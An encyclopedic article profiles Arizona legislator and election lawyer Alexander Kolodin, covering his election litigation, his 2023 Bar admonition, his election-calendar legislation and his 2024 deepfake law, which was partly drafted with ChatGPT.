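# Alexander Kolodin: Arizona election lawyer and state legislator

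## Legal training, election lawsuits and professional discipline

Alexander Kolodin is an election lawyer and Republican politician from Scottsdale, Arizona, who has represented Legislative District 3 in the state House of Representatives since January 2023. He built his practice on lawsuits about how Arizona runs its elections, including failed challenges to the 2020 presidential result for which he later accepted professional discipline. In 2024 he sponsored a state law on deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He used ChatGPT to draft part of the law's definition of the term. He ran for secretary of state in November 2026 and lost to the incumbent, Adrian Fontes, a Democrat and the defendant in several of his lawsuits. His House term ends in January 2027.

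Arizona splits the running of elections between the state and its counties. The elected secretary of state certifies the results and, after consulting the counties, issues the rules in an Elections Procedures Manual. Once the governor and the attorney general approve the manual, it has the force of law and breaking one of its rules is a misdemeanor, as Justice Gould explained in *Arizona Public Integrity Alliance v. Fontes* (2020). In each county, an elected recorder keeps the voter rolls and handles mail voting, including signature verification, which means checking the signature on a mail ballot envelope against those on file for that voter. County boards of supervisors canvass the returns, meaning that they review the totals and then report them to the secretary, as a federal court explained in *Barber et al v. Bennett et al* (2014). *Arizona judge tosses Cochise County election lawsuit*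 (Christie, 2023) reports that a judge let the county's supervisors hand their election administration to the recorder. Courts hear challenges to results and can order officials to do what the law requires.

### Training and practice

Kolodin studied at Georgetown University and taught English and civics before earning a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania. His campaign biography, Alex for AZ's *Meet Alex*, also lists a Reagan fellowship in the center for constitutional litigation at the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix. By 2020 he had his own Phoenix firm, Kolodin Law Group. By November 2022 he was practicing at Davillier Law Group, where Kolodin, Strassburg and Lucero wrote *Defendant David Stevens the Cochise County Recorder's Motion to Dismiss* (2022).

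In the biography he claims three courtroom victories, from 2014, 2020 and 2024. The court records bear out part of each claim.

### The 2014 records case

In 2014 Kolodin represented AUDIT-AZ (Americans United for Democracy, Integrity, and Transparency in Elections), which wanted to inspect the computers Santa Cruz County used to tally votes. On July 9 the group asked the county for ten items, including vendor contracts, the central tabulator's event and audit logs, lists of its files and folders, and its network settings. The county replied in August that the contracts did not exist and that releasing the logs and file lists would compromise security. AUDIT-AZ sued under the public records law.

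Kolodin argued that disclosure would neither harm the election system nor expose anyone's personal information, according to a news report that Muratore (2014) reprinted on his blog. The county's lawyer, John Holman, answered that the county was "right to be cautious" and pointed to a recent theft of Home Depot customers' card data. After the first day of trial, the county relented and produced the logs and file lists on a CD.

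Judge Kimberly Corsaro still ruled that those files were metadata, the data a computer keeps about its own records, and that the public had a right to see them. Her decision, printed in Arizona Daily Independent's *Judge finds against Santa Cruz County supervisors in election integrity case*, also awarded AUDIT-AZ its legal fees because the county had delayed unnecessarily. The group lost on the network settings because an expert had testified that they mattered only if the tabulators were connected to the internet, and the county had shown that they were not. It also lost its claim that the county had failed to maintain proper records.

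Kolodin calls this "one of the first cases that established" election metadata as a public record. He won on that point, but the Arizona Supreme Court had already held, in Justice Bales's opinion in *Lake v. City of Phoenix* (2009), that the public records law covers the metadata in an electronic record, and Corsaro relied on that decision. Tucson Observer (2008) recounted that the Democratic Party in Pima County had also won a court order for the databases of the 2006 primary and general elections. In addition, a county trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. How much election computer data the public may see was still in dispute twelve years later, when the state's appeals court upheld a refusal to release cast vote records, the electronic record of the votes on each ballot. Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Court of Appeals Affirms Denial of Public Records Request* (2026) traces the restriction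 to statutes that protect ballot secrecy and the security of election materials.

### The mail-ballot instruction of 2020

Kolodin's second and more substantial victory concerned overvotes, which occur when a voter marks more candidates than a contest allows. The procedures manual required recorders to warn mail voters that an overvote would not count and that they should ask for a new ballot if they made one. For the March and August 2020 elections, Fontes, then the Maricopa County recorder, instead told voters to cross out the mistake and fill in the oval beside the right name. The attorney general told him on August 11 that this was unlawful. Fontes kept the instruction, and on August 25 Kolodin sued on behalf of the Arizona Public Integrity Alliance, a nonprofit, and its president, Tyler Montague, who was on the county's early voting list.

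The trial judge thought the plaintiffs were probably right about the manual but refused to block the instruction, partly because they had not shown an injury particular to themselves. The Arizona Supreme Court reversed his decision on September 10. In a November 5 opinion, Gould explained that a recorder has only the powers granted by the constitution or a statute, and that under state law the secretary of state writes the ballot instructions and the recorder supplies them.

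Fontes also argued that voters now had a right to correct their ballots by hand, because recent amendments required election workers to examine an apparent overvote and count it if they could tell what the voter meant. Gould answered that the amendments covered how officials handle such ballots and did not change the rule for voters. A voter who followed Fontes's advice would produce a ballot that the machine could not tabulate and that might not count, depending on election workers' judgment, a risk the voter could avoid by using a new ballot. The county also argued that the suit came too late, but by the time of the opinion it had removed the instruction and met its mailing deadlines.

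Kolodin is right that the instruction was illegal and that he beat Fontes over it, but his claim that he "won the right for every Arizona voter to challenge unlawful acts by elections officials" overstates the ruling. The passage concerns standing, the stake a person must have in a dispute before a court will hear it. Arizona courts ordinarily require a "distinct and palpable injury." They relax that test in mandamus, an action to make an official perform a duty over which the law leaves no discretion. A mandamus plaintiff need only be "beneficially interested," and Gould held that Arizona citizens and voters met that test when they sought lawful ballot instructions.

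He took the looser test from an existing statute and from cases going back to 1948. Kolodin's case gave voters a clear and useful precedent for mandamus actions, but the test does not help a voter who objects to how an official used real discretion, and it does not apply to every kind of claim. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2025), citing the case, distinguished standing in mandamus from standing to seek declaratory relief, which is a court's formal statement of a fact or right and does not itself order anyone to act.

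### The suits over the 2020 result

Kolodin's suits after election day went badly from the start. In the first, *Aguilera v. Fontes*, he represented Laurie Aguilera, a voter who said that poll workers had given her a Sharpie, that the ink bled through her ballot, that the machine rejected it and that she could not get another ballot. Maricopa County replied that it preferred Sharpies because they dry quickly, and that it had designed the ballots so that bleed-through would not affect a vote. Katie Hobbs, then secretary of state, called the disenfranchisement claim "patently false," according to Raw Story's *Arizona Republican sanctioned for 2020 evidence-free 'kraken' lawsuit*, a reprint of an Arizona Mirror report. Kolodin withdrew the case soon after filing it. He did so because he could not get a different judge, according to a sympathetic account, The Star News Network's *State Rep Alex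 Kolodin Sentenced to 18 Months Probation by Arizona Bar* (2023).

Kolodin filed again for Aguilera and a second voter, Donovan Drobina. The tabulator had also rejected Drobina's ballot, and he had been told to leave it in a box for later counting. Kolodin argued that Arizona law entitles voters to have a machine count their ballots with "perfect accuracy." He offered an expert on voting systems, but Judge Margaret Mahoney excluded the expert's testimony about tabulators because he had examined a different version of the county's system. She dismissed the case on November 29, 2020, quoting the expert's own statement that "there's nothing perfect in this world, including voting systems." She found no evidence that the machine, rather than the voter, had caused the problem, and noted that Aguilera's request to vote again was impossible because the polls had closed.

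Kolodin appealed. The dispute was partly about whether the county had let the public see enough of electronic adjudication, in which workers use a screen to review ballots that a machine cannot read. Maricopa County (2021) replied that the state's rules did not require it to broadcast the process in the detail Aguilera wanted, and its lawyers cited Kolodin's supreme court victory throughout their brief. The Star News Network reported that the appeals court dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction.

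The federal suit, *Bowyer v. Ducey*, was far larger. Filed on December 2, 2020, it was one of the cases that the Trump lawyer Sidney Powell promoted as "the Kraken." Kolodin served as local counsel, which lawyers from outside Arizona need to bring a case in the federal court there. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Bowyer v. Ducey* (2020) lists him and a colleague from his firm as counsel alongside Powell and L. Lin Wood. Their clients were the eleven Republican nominees for presidential elector and three Republican county chairs. The plaintiffs alleged that officials had counted or fabricated hundreds of thousands of illegal ballots, and they asked the judge to make the governor "de-certify" Joe Biden's win of more than ten thousand votes. They also wanted the state's voting machines and ballots seized.

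Judge Diane Humetewa dismissed everything a week later. Her order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona rests on several independent grounds, and most of them would have sunk the case even if its evidence had been good:

- **Standing.** The electors said they were candidates who had lost an office. Humetewa held that Arizona electors only perform a ministerial task, since the law makes them vote for whoever won the state. Donald Trump, who plainly had a stake, was not a plaintiff. The claim of vote "dilution" failed too, because that doctrine concerns votes that carry unequal weight and not votes that someone should not have counted.
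- **Abstention.** The Arizona Supreme Court had ruled the day before in *Ward v. Jackson*, a parallel challenge in which the trial judge found no misconduct, no fraud and no effect on the outcome. Six of the eight factors that federal judges weigh in such cases favored leaving the matter to the state courts.
- **The Eleventh Amendment.** It bars federal judges from ordering state officials to obey state law, and most of the complaint was about state election law. The plaintiffs also wanted to undo a past act, where the exception they needed covers only continuing violations.
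- **Delay.** They had waited nearly a month after the election to sue.

The Healthy Elections Project's *COVID-Related Election Litigation Tracker*, a Stanford database, also lists mootness and failure to state a claim as grounds for dismissal. Humetewa called the allegations "sorely wanting of relevant or reliable evidence." The attachments ran to more than 300 pages, much of it anonymous testimony, hearsay and analysis of other elections. Reagan (2023) summed up the dismissal with the words "without possible merit" in *Unsuccessful Suit to Overturn Arizona's 2020 Presidential Election Results*, a case study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

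In the September overvote case, Kolodin argued that an official had departed from a written rule, and the county could carry out the remedy before mailing the ballots. In *Bowyer*, by contrast, he asked a court to throw out an election in which about 3.4 million people had voted.

### Clients of 2021 and 2022

Kolodin also filed a defamation suit that grew out of the 2020 election. In January 2021, 42 Democratic legislators signed a letter asking the Justice Department and the FBI to investigate whether several Republicans had encouraged the attack on the US Capitol. Kolodin sued only one of them, House Democratic leader Charlene Fernandez, on behalf of Congressman Paul Gosar and the legislators Mark Finchem and Anthony Kern. Judge Levi Gunderson held that the First Amendment protected the letter. He also found that the plaintiffs had sued a political opponent "primarily for purposes of harassment,"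 and that much of the complaint read as if written for someone other than a judge, Raw Story reported. He ordered the three politicians to pay $75,000 toward Fernandez's legal fees but imposed no penalty on their lawyers.

That spring the state Senate hired a private company, Cyber Ninjas, to review Maricopa County's 2020 ballots, and Kolodin represented the company when Democrats went to court to stop the review. In April 2021 the company asked the court to keep its policies and procedures from the public, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Alexander Kolodin*, an index of the newspaper's coverage of him. Kolodin had earlier sued a county to open its election logs. The day after the request, the judge said he was not yet convinced that the review protected the rights of the county's voters. In August Kolodin represented a teacher who claimed that a ban on mask mandates already applied to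 the Phoenix Union district, and a judge refused to grant an immediate restraining order.

Kelli Ward, who chaired the Arizona Republican Party and was one of the *Bowyer* plaintiffs, hired Kolodin to keep her phone records from the congressional committee investigating January 6. In an August 2022 filing, he argued that the Republicans who signed up as Trump electors were only preparing a backup in case a legal challenge succeeded. In October, a federal judge declined to delay the handover, and the US Supreme Court rejected Ward's request in November, the Arizona Capitol Times reported. Kolodin also represented Gosar when opponents tried to remove the congressman from the 2022 ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment, which disqualifies people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. The Arizona Supreme Court kept Gosar on the ballot.

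In November 2022, Kolodin defended David Stevens, the Cochise County recorder, after a retirees' group sued over the Republican county supervisors' plan to count every ballot by hand. A judge blocked the full hand count the day before the election. Votebeat (2022) reported that the secretary of state's office had also considered it illegal.

### Litigation from the House

Kolodin kept practicing law after he took his seat in January 2023. He represented Republicans in a lawsuit, begun in 2022, against no-excuse early voting, which lets any Arizonan vote by mail without giving a reason. The state constitution requires secrecy in voting, and the plaintiffs argued that a ballot marked at home cannot guarantee it. In *Arizona Republican Party v. Fontes*, the Arizona Court of Appeals explained that the guarantee arose because early Americans voted aloud or by show of hands and often faced bribery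 and intimidation. The judges agreed with the trial court that the mail-voting laws adequately preserve secrecy, and the challenge had failed by June 2023.

He also defended Clean Elections USA in a federal suit over voter intimidation at ballot drop boxes, which ended in a settlement. Another client was Abe Hamadeh, the Republican who narrowly lost the 2022 race for attorney general. In December 2023, while chairing a legislative panel, Kolodin questioned a former chief justice about printer failures on election day and drew out testimony that could have helped his client Hamadeh, the Arizona Capitol Times reported.

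### The State Bar agreement

By then the State Bar of Arizona, which regulates lawyers and investigates complaints against them, had acted on the earlier cases. On November 6, 2023, Kolodin signed an agreement covering four lawsuits: the two *Aguilera* cases, *Bowyer* and the defamation suit against Fernandez. A committee of the state supreme court accepted it five to two, with two members not taking part.

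*Final Judgment and Order* (Attorney Discipline Probable Cause Committee of the Supreme Court of Arizona, 2023), dated December 11, admonishes Kolodin under two ethical rules. ER 3.1 forbids a lawyer to bring a claim without a good-faith basis in law and fact, and ER 8.4(d) forbids conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice. An admonition is the mildest formal sanction in Arizona, below reprimand, suspension and disbarment. The order also put Kolodin on probation for 18 months, which could end after a year if he met the terms, and required him to pay $2,696.15 in costs. He had to take five ethics courses, including one on meritorious claims and another on candor toward courts, and submit his handwritten notes as proof.

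Accounts differ on how much Kolodin conceded. The Star News Network stressed that he admitted breaking the two rules without having to admit any specific wrongdoing. Raw Story quoted a finding that he had "violated his duty to the legal profession, the legal system, and the public," and reported that the cases had no evidence, misstated Arizona law and sought illegal remedies. The agreement counted his multiple offenses and his experience against him, but also recorded that he had no earlier discipline and had cooperated.

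Kolodin told 12News in a statement that the complaints came from "radical left wing activists" and that "political operatives" were gaming the Bar. He said he had settled to protect his team and let them put the matter behind them. He has a point about the complainants, who included the 65 Project, a group formed to pursue lawyers who had contested the 2020 result, and several progressive lawyers, among them a former Bar president and a member of its board. But their politics do not bear on whether the lawsuits had a basis, and judges had rejected three of the four before Kolodin signed the settlement. Earlier in 2023, he had argued for moving lawyer discipline from the Bar to the supreme court, saying he would rather be judged by its members. A supreme court committee chaired by a retired judge approved his admonition.

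A week after the order, the Arizona Capitol Times reported that Kolodin had filed his own Bar complaint against the Cochise County attorney, who had advised the supervisors that their full hand count would be illegal.

### The 2024 voter-roll suit

The last victory listed in Kolodin's campaign biography is from 2024. According to the biography, Fontes, by then secretary of state, "refused to comply with his obligations under the National Voter Registration Act" and Kolodin "took him to court and won again." It does not name the case. The closest match is *1789 Foundation v. Fontes*, which a group called Citizen AG and one voter filed on October 30, six days before the presidential election.

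The federal act governs how states remove the registrations of people who have moved. Officials send a notice, and if the voter does not answer, they must wait through two federal elections before removing the name. Citizen AG had asked Fontes's office for records of such voters, but the office said it had none. After doing its own research, the group alleged that more than 1.2 million people who had ignored a notice were still on the active rolls. In its *Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order or, in the Alternative, Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the group asked for the records before the election and for an order requiring Fontes to coordinate the removal of ineligible registrants.

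The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2024) heard the motion on November 1. It refused to have the 1.2 million names removed but ordered the state to hand over its records on maintaining the rolls, according to Democracy Docket's *Arizona Voter Roll Maintenance Challenge (1789 Foundation)*, a summary on a site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias. If this is the case Kolodin means, he can fairly claim credit for obtaining the records, but the court granted them at a preliminary stage and denied the request that would have changed who could vote. The plaintiffs dropped the suit the following May without a final ruling on whether Fontes had broken the act.

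## First term in the Arizona House, 2023 to 2024

### Winning a seat

In August 2020, three weeks before he sued Fontes over the mail-ballot instruction, Kolodin lost the Republican primary for the state Senate in District 23 to the incumbent, Michelle Ugenti-Rita, by 60.4 percent to 39.6. He had told Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, that his priorities were lower taxes and less regulation, gun rights and border security, and had not mentioned how Arizona runs its elections.

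Two years later he ran for the House in District 3, which includes north Scottsdale and Fountain Hills. Each district elects two representatives, so the top two candidates in a party's primary advance to the general election. Five Republicans ran. Joseph Chaplik, the incumbent, took 39.0 percent of the vote, and Kolodin came second with 21.6 percent, about 4,000 votes ahead of Darin Mitchell, a former legislator. No Democrat was on the general election ballot, so the primary in effect decided the race. Chaplik and Kolodin faced only two write-in candidates, Georgia Flanagan and John Skirbst, who received 0.4 and 0.3 percent, though some accounts say the two Republicans ran unopposed.

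### Committee seats

Kolodin took office on January 9, 2023, in a House of 31 Republicans and 29 Democrats. Speaker Ben Toma made him vice chair of the Municipal Oversight and Elections Committee, and the Arizona House of Representatives' *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2023) lists him in that role. He also sat on Judiciary and on Natural Resources, Energy and Water, according to Copper State News' *Speaker-Elect Toma Announces Assignments, Committees* (2022).

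These committees hear bills in their fields and vote on whether to advance them. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and can stop a bill by not scheduling one. Kolodin chaired none of the three, but Republicans had so few votes to spare that one dissenter could put a bill at risk.

In January 2024, Kolodin voted against a bill sponsored by Gail Griffin, the Republican who chaired the Natural Resources committee, and by the end of the month he had lost his seat on it. Many of the bills he had blocked or delayed there went back on the agenda and passed easily, according to *Shuffling the Deck*, an article in the political newsletter Arizona Agenda. Griffin said that the two of them "get along fine" and would not discuss whether he lost the seat because of his votes. *Shuffling the Deck* inferred from the timing that he did, and no other explanation seems more likely. On Judiciary he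 often voted "present" instead of yes, and House leaders added another Republican to dilute his vote. Around the same time he gained a seat on Rules, which reviews bills before they reach the floor.

Kolodin chaired only one committee, the temporary Ad Hoc Committee on Oversight, Accountability and Big Tech. Toma created it in August 2023 to look into government censorship, the manipulation of internet platforms and the use of AI. It held hearings between sessions, but any resulting legislation would still have to go through the standing committees.

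### The signature verification bill of 2023

Kolodin's first major election bill, HB 2322, concerned signature verification. State law already required recorders to verify signatures and contact any voter whose signatures were inconsistent, but it set no criteria for the comparison. In July 2020, Katie Hobbs, then secretary of state, had issued a guide that election workers used as a reference. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2322*, the bill would have made her guide the minimum standard and required officials to reject any signature they could not verify under it.

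The House passed the bill 47 to 13 on February 22, 2023. Sixteen of the 29 Democrats supported it, and it included a change that one of them, Laura Terech, had requested, according to YourValley's *Scottsdale lawmaker questions Hobbs' veto of bipartisan election bill* (2023). Kolodin called Hobbs's procedures "detailed and robust" in the Arizona House of Representatives' statement *Bipartisan House Coalition Passes Rep. Kolodin's Bill to Adopt Signature Verification Rules* (2023). When the bill went to the governor, he thanked Secretary of State Fontes for working with him on it. Neither Fontes nor the counties opposed it, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *Bipartisan Election Reform Bill Adding Verification Rules for Early Voting* (2023).

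Senate Democrats opposed the ballot signature verification bill. Priya Sundareshan argued that it would constrain future secretaries of state, according to The Star News Network's *Gov. Katie Hobbs Vetoes Bipartisan Ballot Signature Verification Bill* (2023). The Senate passed it 16 to 14 along party lines on April 4. Hobbs, by then governor, vetoed it two days later. She said the standards were already several years old and belonged in the Elections Procedures Manual or in guidance that the secretary could develop with the counties.

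Kolodin asked what ground could be more common than turning Hobbs's own rules into law, a fair question for a governor who had promised to work across party lines. He was only half right when he complained that she preferred non-binding guidance to enforceable rules. Guidance does not bind the counties, but the manual does, as his 2020 victory over Fontes had shown. The two sides really differed over who could change the rules later, since state officials can revise the manual, but not a statute, without the legislature.

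### Water for Rio Verde Foothills

In early 2023, residents of Rio Verde Foothills, an unincorporated community near Scottsdale, were short of water because the city had stopped supplying it. Kolodin proposed several measures. Some would have guaranteed the residents a supply, and another would have barred Maricopa County from issuing new building permits there while officials worked out a long-term solution. HB 2561, which he sponsored with the district's other two legislators, passed the House 46 to 13 on April 10.

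Some accounts credit that bill with ending the shortage, but Kolodin does not list it among his bills that became law. In his candidate profile, AZ Voter Guide's *Kolodin, Alexander*, he says he resolved the crisis through an amendment to "unrelated water legislation." The law that restored the water was therefore someone else's bill, which he had amended. It passed in June, and by September Scottsdale was preparing to resume deliveries.

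### The printer hearing

On December 28, 2023, seventeen days after the State Bar case ended in his admonition, Kolodin chaired a hearing of his ad hoc committee. The Arizona House of Representatives' *Interim Meeting Notice* (2023) lists Ruth McGregor, a former chief justice of the Arizona Supreme Court, as the only scheduled witness. Maricopa County had asked her to find out why tabulators rejected ballots from some of the printers at its vote centers on election day in 2022. She had concluded that changes to the paper caused the problem and that nobody had acted maliciously, according to Arizona Public Radio's *paper changes caused Maricopa County election printer failure* (2023). The county had used heavier paper and a ballot an inch longer than in the primary, and the toner on some ballots did not stick.

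Kolodin's client Hamadeh had lost his race by 280 votes and was asking the Court of Appeals for a new trial. Hamadeh argued that the printer failures had lost him votes because some people gave up waiting and left. A month before the hearing, another lawyer had filed a separate suit for him on the same ground.

Kolodin asked McGregor whether people who left after an hour in line had lost their vote. She said they had not lost it "because of the printer error," since voters could leave any ballot the tabulator rejected in a secure drawer to be counted later. He then got her to confirm that she had never practiced election law or handled a case about voting technology, and that she had not tried to count how many voters left. YourValley's *Hamadeh attorney grills former Supreme Court justice on election printer failures* reports the exchanges at length.

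Howard Fischer, a veteran statehouse reporter, wrote in This Is Tucson that Kolodin had used an "unrelated position" to obtain testimony that could help his client. Kolodin replied that the printers were "totally a technology issue," that he wanted a fix before the 2024 election, and that he did not represent Hamadeh in the new suit. Toma saw nothing improper, though he acknowledged he had not watched the hearing.

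The committee's mandate was broad enough to cover printers, and a legislator could reasonably ask whether the county had fixed them. According to Fronteras Desk's *GOP lawmakers worry Maricopa County will have more printer problems*, Kolodin said that Maricopa "might not be on the right track," and McGregor answered that it might be on "precisely the right track." Kolodin's questions about voters who had left the line, and about McGregor's qualifications, had much more to do with contesting the 2022 result than with preparing for 2024. Kolodin had a client in the dispute, and a colleague who did not could have asked them.

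### The election calendar of 2024

Kolodin's most important election law of the term, HB 2785, resolved a conflict between a state law and a federal law, both passed in 2022. The state law, sponsored by Ugenti-Rita, who had beaten Kolodin in 2020, raised the margin that triggers an automatic recount from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Congress passed the federal law, the Electoral Count Reform Act, partly in response to rival slates of electors such as the one Arizona Republicans had sent in 2020. The act required states to certify their presidential electors by December 11, 2024, as the Brennan Center's *Arizona Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* explains.

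Arizona could not start a recount until the secretary of state had completed the statewide canvass. After the 2022 election, half the counties were still working on the statewide recounts on December 11, and the recounts were not final until December 29, according to Votebeat's *Arizona's presidential election timeline doesn't work. Election officials want a quick fix* (2023). A close presidential race in 2024 could therefore have made the state miss the federal deadline.

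The primary posed a similar problem. It was scheduled for August 6, and counties had to send general election ballots to military and overseas voters by September 21. A recount after the primary would have left counties four days to design, proof and print those ballots, which usually takes weeks. Votebeat's *Why Arizona is worried about finishing the presidential election on time* (2024) reported that election directors had calculated they needed to save 19 days before the September deadline and 17 before the one in December. The directors had asked for a special session in the fall of 2023 but did not get one. By February they were warning that February 9 was the last day lawmakers could move the primary.

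Democrats at first wanted to undo the 2022 recount law, while Republicans preferred to change the calendar, according to Fronteras Desk's *AZ Legislature passes bipartisan solution to looming elections problem*. Kolodin introduced HB 2785 on February 5. In a joint press release, Arizona Senate Republicans' *Republican Lawmakers Introduce Comprehensive Solution to Correct Election Deadline Conflicts* (2024), he said that the problem was "highly unlikely to occur in 2024" and that he had accepted this "more complicated solution" in exchange for signature verification and other changes. Joe Biden had won the state in 2020 by about 0.3 percent, so a recount was a real risk, although Donald Trump's margin in 2024 was too wide for one.

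Two committees approved the bill on party-line votes on February 6, and that night lawmakers, county officials and Hobbs negotiated in the Capitol basement. Kolodin had said that the signature rules would come out "only over my dead body," and they stayed in. Votebeat's *Arizona moves up 2024 primary as part of bipartisan fixes* (2024) reported that he made other concessions and told Republican colleagues the next day that he was angry enough to "pull the freakin' bill." The bill passed the House 56 to 2 and the Senate 24 to 2 on February 8. Hobbs signed it on February 9, the last possible day, and it took effect immediately because it had passed as an emergency measure with a two-thirds vote.

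The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2785/S.B. 1733* sets out the new schedule. Applied to 2024, the main changes were these:

| Step | Old rule | HB 2785 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | August 6 | July 30 |
| County canvass of the general election | Within 20 days | By November 21 |
| Statewide canvass | By December 2 | By November 25 |
| Request for a court-ordered recount | After the statewide canvass | Within 24 hours of the last county canvass or its deadline |
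| Time to fix a mail ballot signature in a federal election | Five business days | Five calendar days |

The change in the fourth row helped most with meeting the December deadline, because counties no longer had to wait for the secretary before starting a recount. The law also ended the counties' power to postpone a canvass when returns were missing and cut the time for proofing ballots from five days to two.

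The main gain for Republicans was the signature standard that Hobbs had vetoed ten months earlier. Under it, a reviewer first checks "broad" characteristics, such as the writing's type, speed, spacing and size, and may accept the signature if these are clearly consistent with the voter's record. If they are not, the reviewer checks "local" characteristics, such as loops, pen lifts and how strokes begin and end. If the reviewer finds a combination of broad and local differences that they cannot reasonably explain, the signature goes to a second review under the same standards.

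Kolodin also won a law requiring all fifteen Arizona counties to post their election system's log files online within 48 hours of finishing the count. In 2014 he had to sue to get such logs from one county. From 2026, voters who drop off a mail ballot in person may also skip signature verification by showing identification.

Democrats blocked a plan to move the primary to May starting in 2026 and another to close high schools on election day so that they could serve as polling places. They also got the shorter period for fixing signatures to expire after 2026, and county offices had to open on the weekend after the election to help voters fix their signatures in time. Last-minute amendments specified that signatures need not match exactly and that reviewers need not check each characteristic separately. Votebeat noted that this would make it harder to contest an election by claiming that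 workers had reviewed signatures carelessly, as Republican Kari Lake had done after losing the 2022 race for governor. An early provision would have let candidates decline a recount, but the Senate's fact sheet shows that lawmakers removed it.

Hobbs acknowledged that she, in Fischer's words for This Is Tucson, "really didn't get anything out of the deal," and said she had only kept the package from getting worse. She had wanted to repeal the higher recount margin, but Republicans refused. Her remark somewhat understates what she gained, since the state needed the new calendar and she had stopped the May primary. But she also signed a signature standard she had rejected the year before, which Kolodin got by attaching it to a bill both parties needed.

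The standard probably changed less than either side suggested. County recorders told Votebeat that it would not alter how they worked, because they already trained staff with the same list. Pima County's recorder disagreed, warning in *Gabriella Cázares-Kelly's Statement on Election Timeline Legislation* (2024) that the rules could lead to more rejected signatures and to litigation that would delay results. The court case that November was instead about the shorter time for fixing signatures, which the American Civil Liberties Union and the League of United Latin American Citizens challenged and the state supreme court upheld, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *AZ's new election law tightens time to meet federal deadlines* (2024).

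### Other laws and re-election

In his AZ Voter Guide profile, Kolodin lists several smaller successes from the term. One law requires officials to reject petition sheets for a new political party if they contain signatures more than 24 months old. Another lets state university students opt out of funding organizations that conflict with their religious beliefs. HB 2394, his law on deepfakes, took effect in May 2024.

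He ran for re-election that year while still on probation with the State Bar. He and Chaplik were the only Republicans in the July primary for the district's two seats, so both advanced, Chaplik with 53.9 percent of the vote and Kolodin with 46.1 percent. This time they had a Democratic opponent, Richard Corles, on the general election ballot. Chaplik received 93,596 votes (39.4 percent), Kolodin 88,693 (37.3 percent) and Corles 55,372 (23.3 percent).

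## The 2024 deepfake law and the use of ChatGPT

Kolodin's HB 2394 lets a person who appears in a deepfake ask a judge to declare that it is fake. Candidates can win only that declaration, because the judge cannot order anyone to take the deepfake down or fine its maker. Kolodin intended these limits. The law drew national attention in May 2024, largely because he revealed after the signing that ChatGPT had written part of it.

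### Kolodin's reasons

Before the bill passed, Kolodin argued that a convincing enough deepfake could swing an election. A candidate could show reporters a court order and ask them to stop treating the fake as real, as Dorman reported in *AZ lawmaker proposes how candidates deal with deepfakes*. But Kolodin thought speech law called for caution, and that on a subject like this "you really want to start very, very small."

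He also did not trust legislators to judge political speech. He told the Guardian that they would be like a fox guarding the hen house and would criminalize anything that made them look silly, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024). He thought trying to force such material off the internet was futile, and said that deepfakes had "a legitimate role to play in our political discourse."

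Kolodin worried most about public disorder. He pointed to a crude fake of President Biden announcing a military draft, which people had shared roughly 2.5 million times by mid-April 2024. He said there would have been "blood in the streets" if it had been slightly better, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024). A podcast from The Economist had already fooled him with an artificial copy of its host's voice.

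The Biden video is an awkward example for Kolodin's bill. Only Biden could have sued over it, and the judge would have had two working days to rule, while the kind of panic Kolodin described could start within hours. The law suits slower problems, such as a false clip that circulates for a week or two while reporters try to verify it.

### What ChatGPT wrote

Kolodin told NBC News that he was "really struggling with the technical aspects" of defining a deepfake, so he asked ChatGPT, which he called "the subject matter expert." The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law* relayed the interview. He also gave the Guardian a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which the newspaper described as similar to language in the bill's definition. The blog Crooks and Liars (2024) reprinted the Guardian passage. Kolodin said that he added the exceptions for satire, criticism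 and artistic expression himself, and that several human lawyers reviewed the language.

The word "similar" leaves some doubt about which words in the law ChatGPT wrote. The most likely are those on "deep generative methods and artificial intelligence techniques," because Kolodin said he had needed help with the technological processing that makes something a deepfake. That clause is the same in the introduced bill and the final law, which fits his remark to NBC that ChatGPT's portion was "probably one of the least amended."

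Governor Hobbs did not know that Kolodin had used ChatGPT on the bill when she signed it, her spokesperson confirmed. Kolodin said he "kind of wanted it to be a surprise." Hobbs would not say whether using AI this way was wise. MultiState, a government relations company that tracks AI legislation, told KJZZ that no state had previously enacted a bill regulating AI that its sponsor had drafted with AI. A Massachusetts sponsor had used AI to draft a bill regulating AI in 2023, but it had not become law.

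Bill Kramer, MultiState's vice president, said that most AI-drafted legislation so far had been a "gimmick" to win visibility and friendly press. He was speaking of such bills in general, but Kolodin's account gives some support to that criticism in his case. Kolodin had planned the surprise, and he told the Guardian that he used ChatGPT partly because it was a fun way to demonstrate the technology. Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who sits on a faculty committee on AI ethics, thought that what mattered was the user's intent and whether the user took responsibility for the result. Kolodin did take responsibility, and he did not claim that the chatbot had replaced legal review. The definition itself, however, has some real weaknesses.

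### The five-part definition

The law is section 16-1023 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, which the legislature publishes as *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*. Its term for a deepfake is "digital impersonation," meaning synthetic media, "typically video, audio or still image," that meets all five of these requirements:

1. Someone used AI to replace one person's likeness or voice convincingly with another's, or to simulate a person's likeness or voice in some other way.
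2. The maker intended to deceive, or to lead reasonable viewers or listeners to believe that the content was authentic.
3. Reasonable viewers or listeners would take it for a true and accurate depiction of something the person said or did.
4. It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression.
5. The person depicted did not make it or consent to it.

The first requirement, probably ChatGPT's contribution, makes the law depend on how a fake was made as well as on the result. The law does not cover someone who splices a real speech without AI to reverse its meaning, although this can mislead just as many voters. A candidate must also prove that the maker used AI, which could be hard to do in two days if the maker is anonymous.

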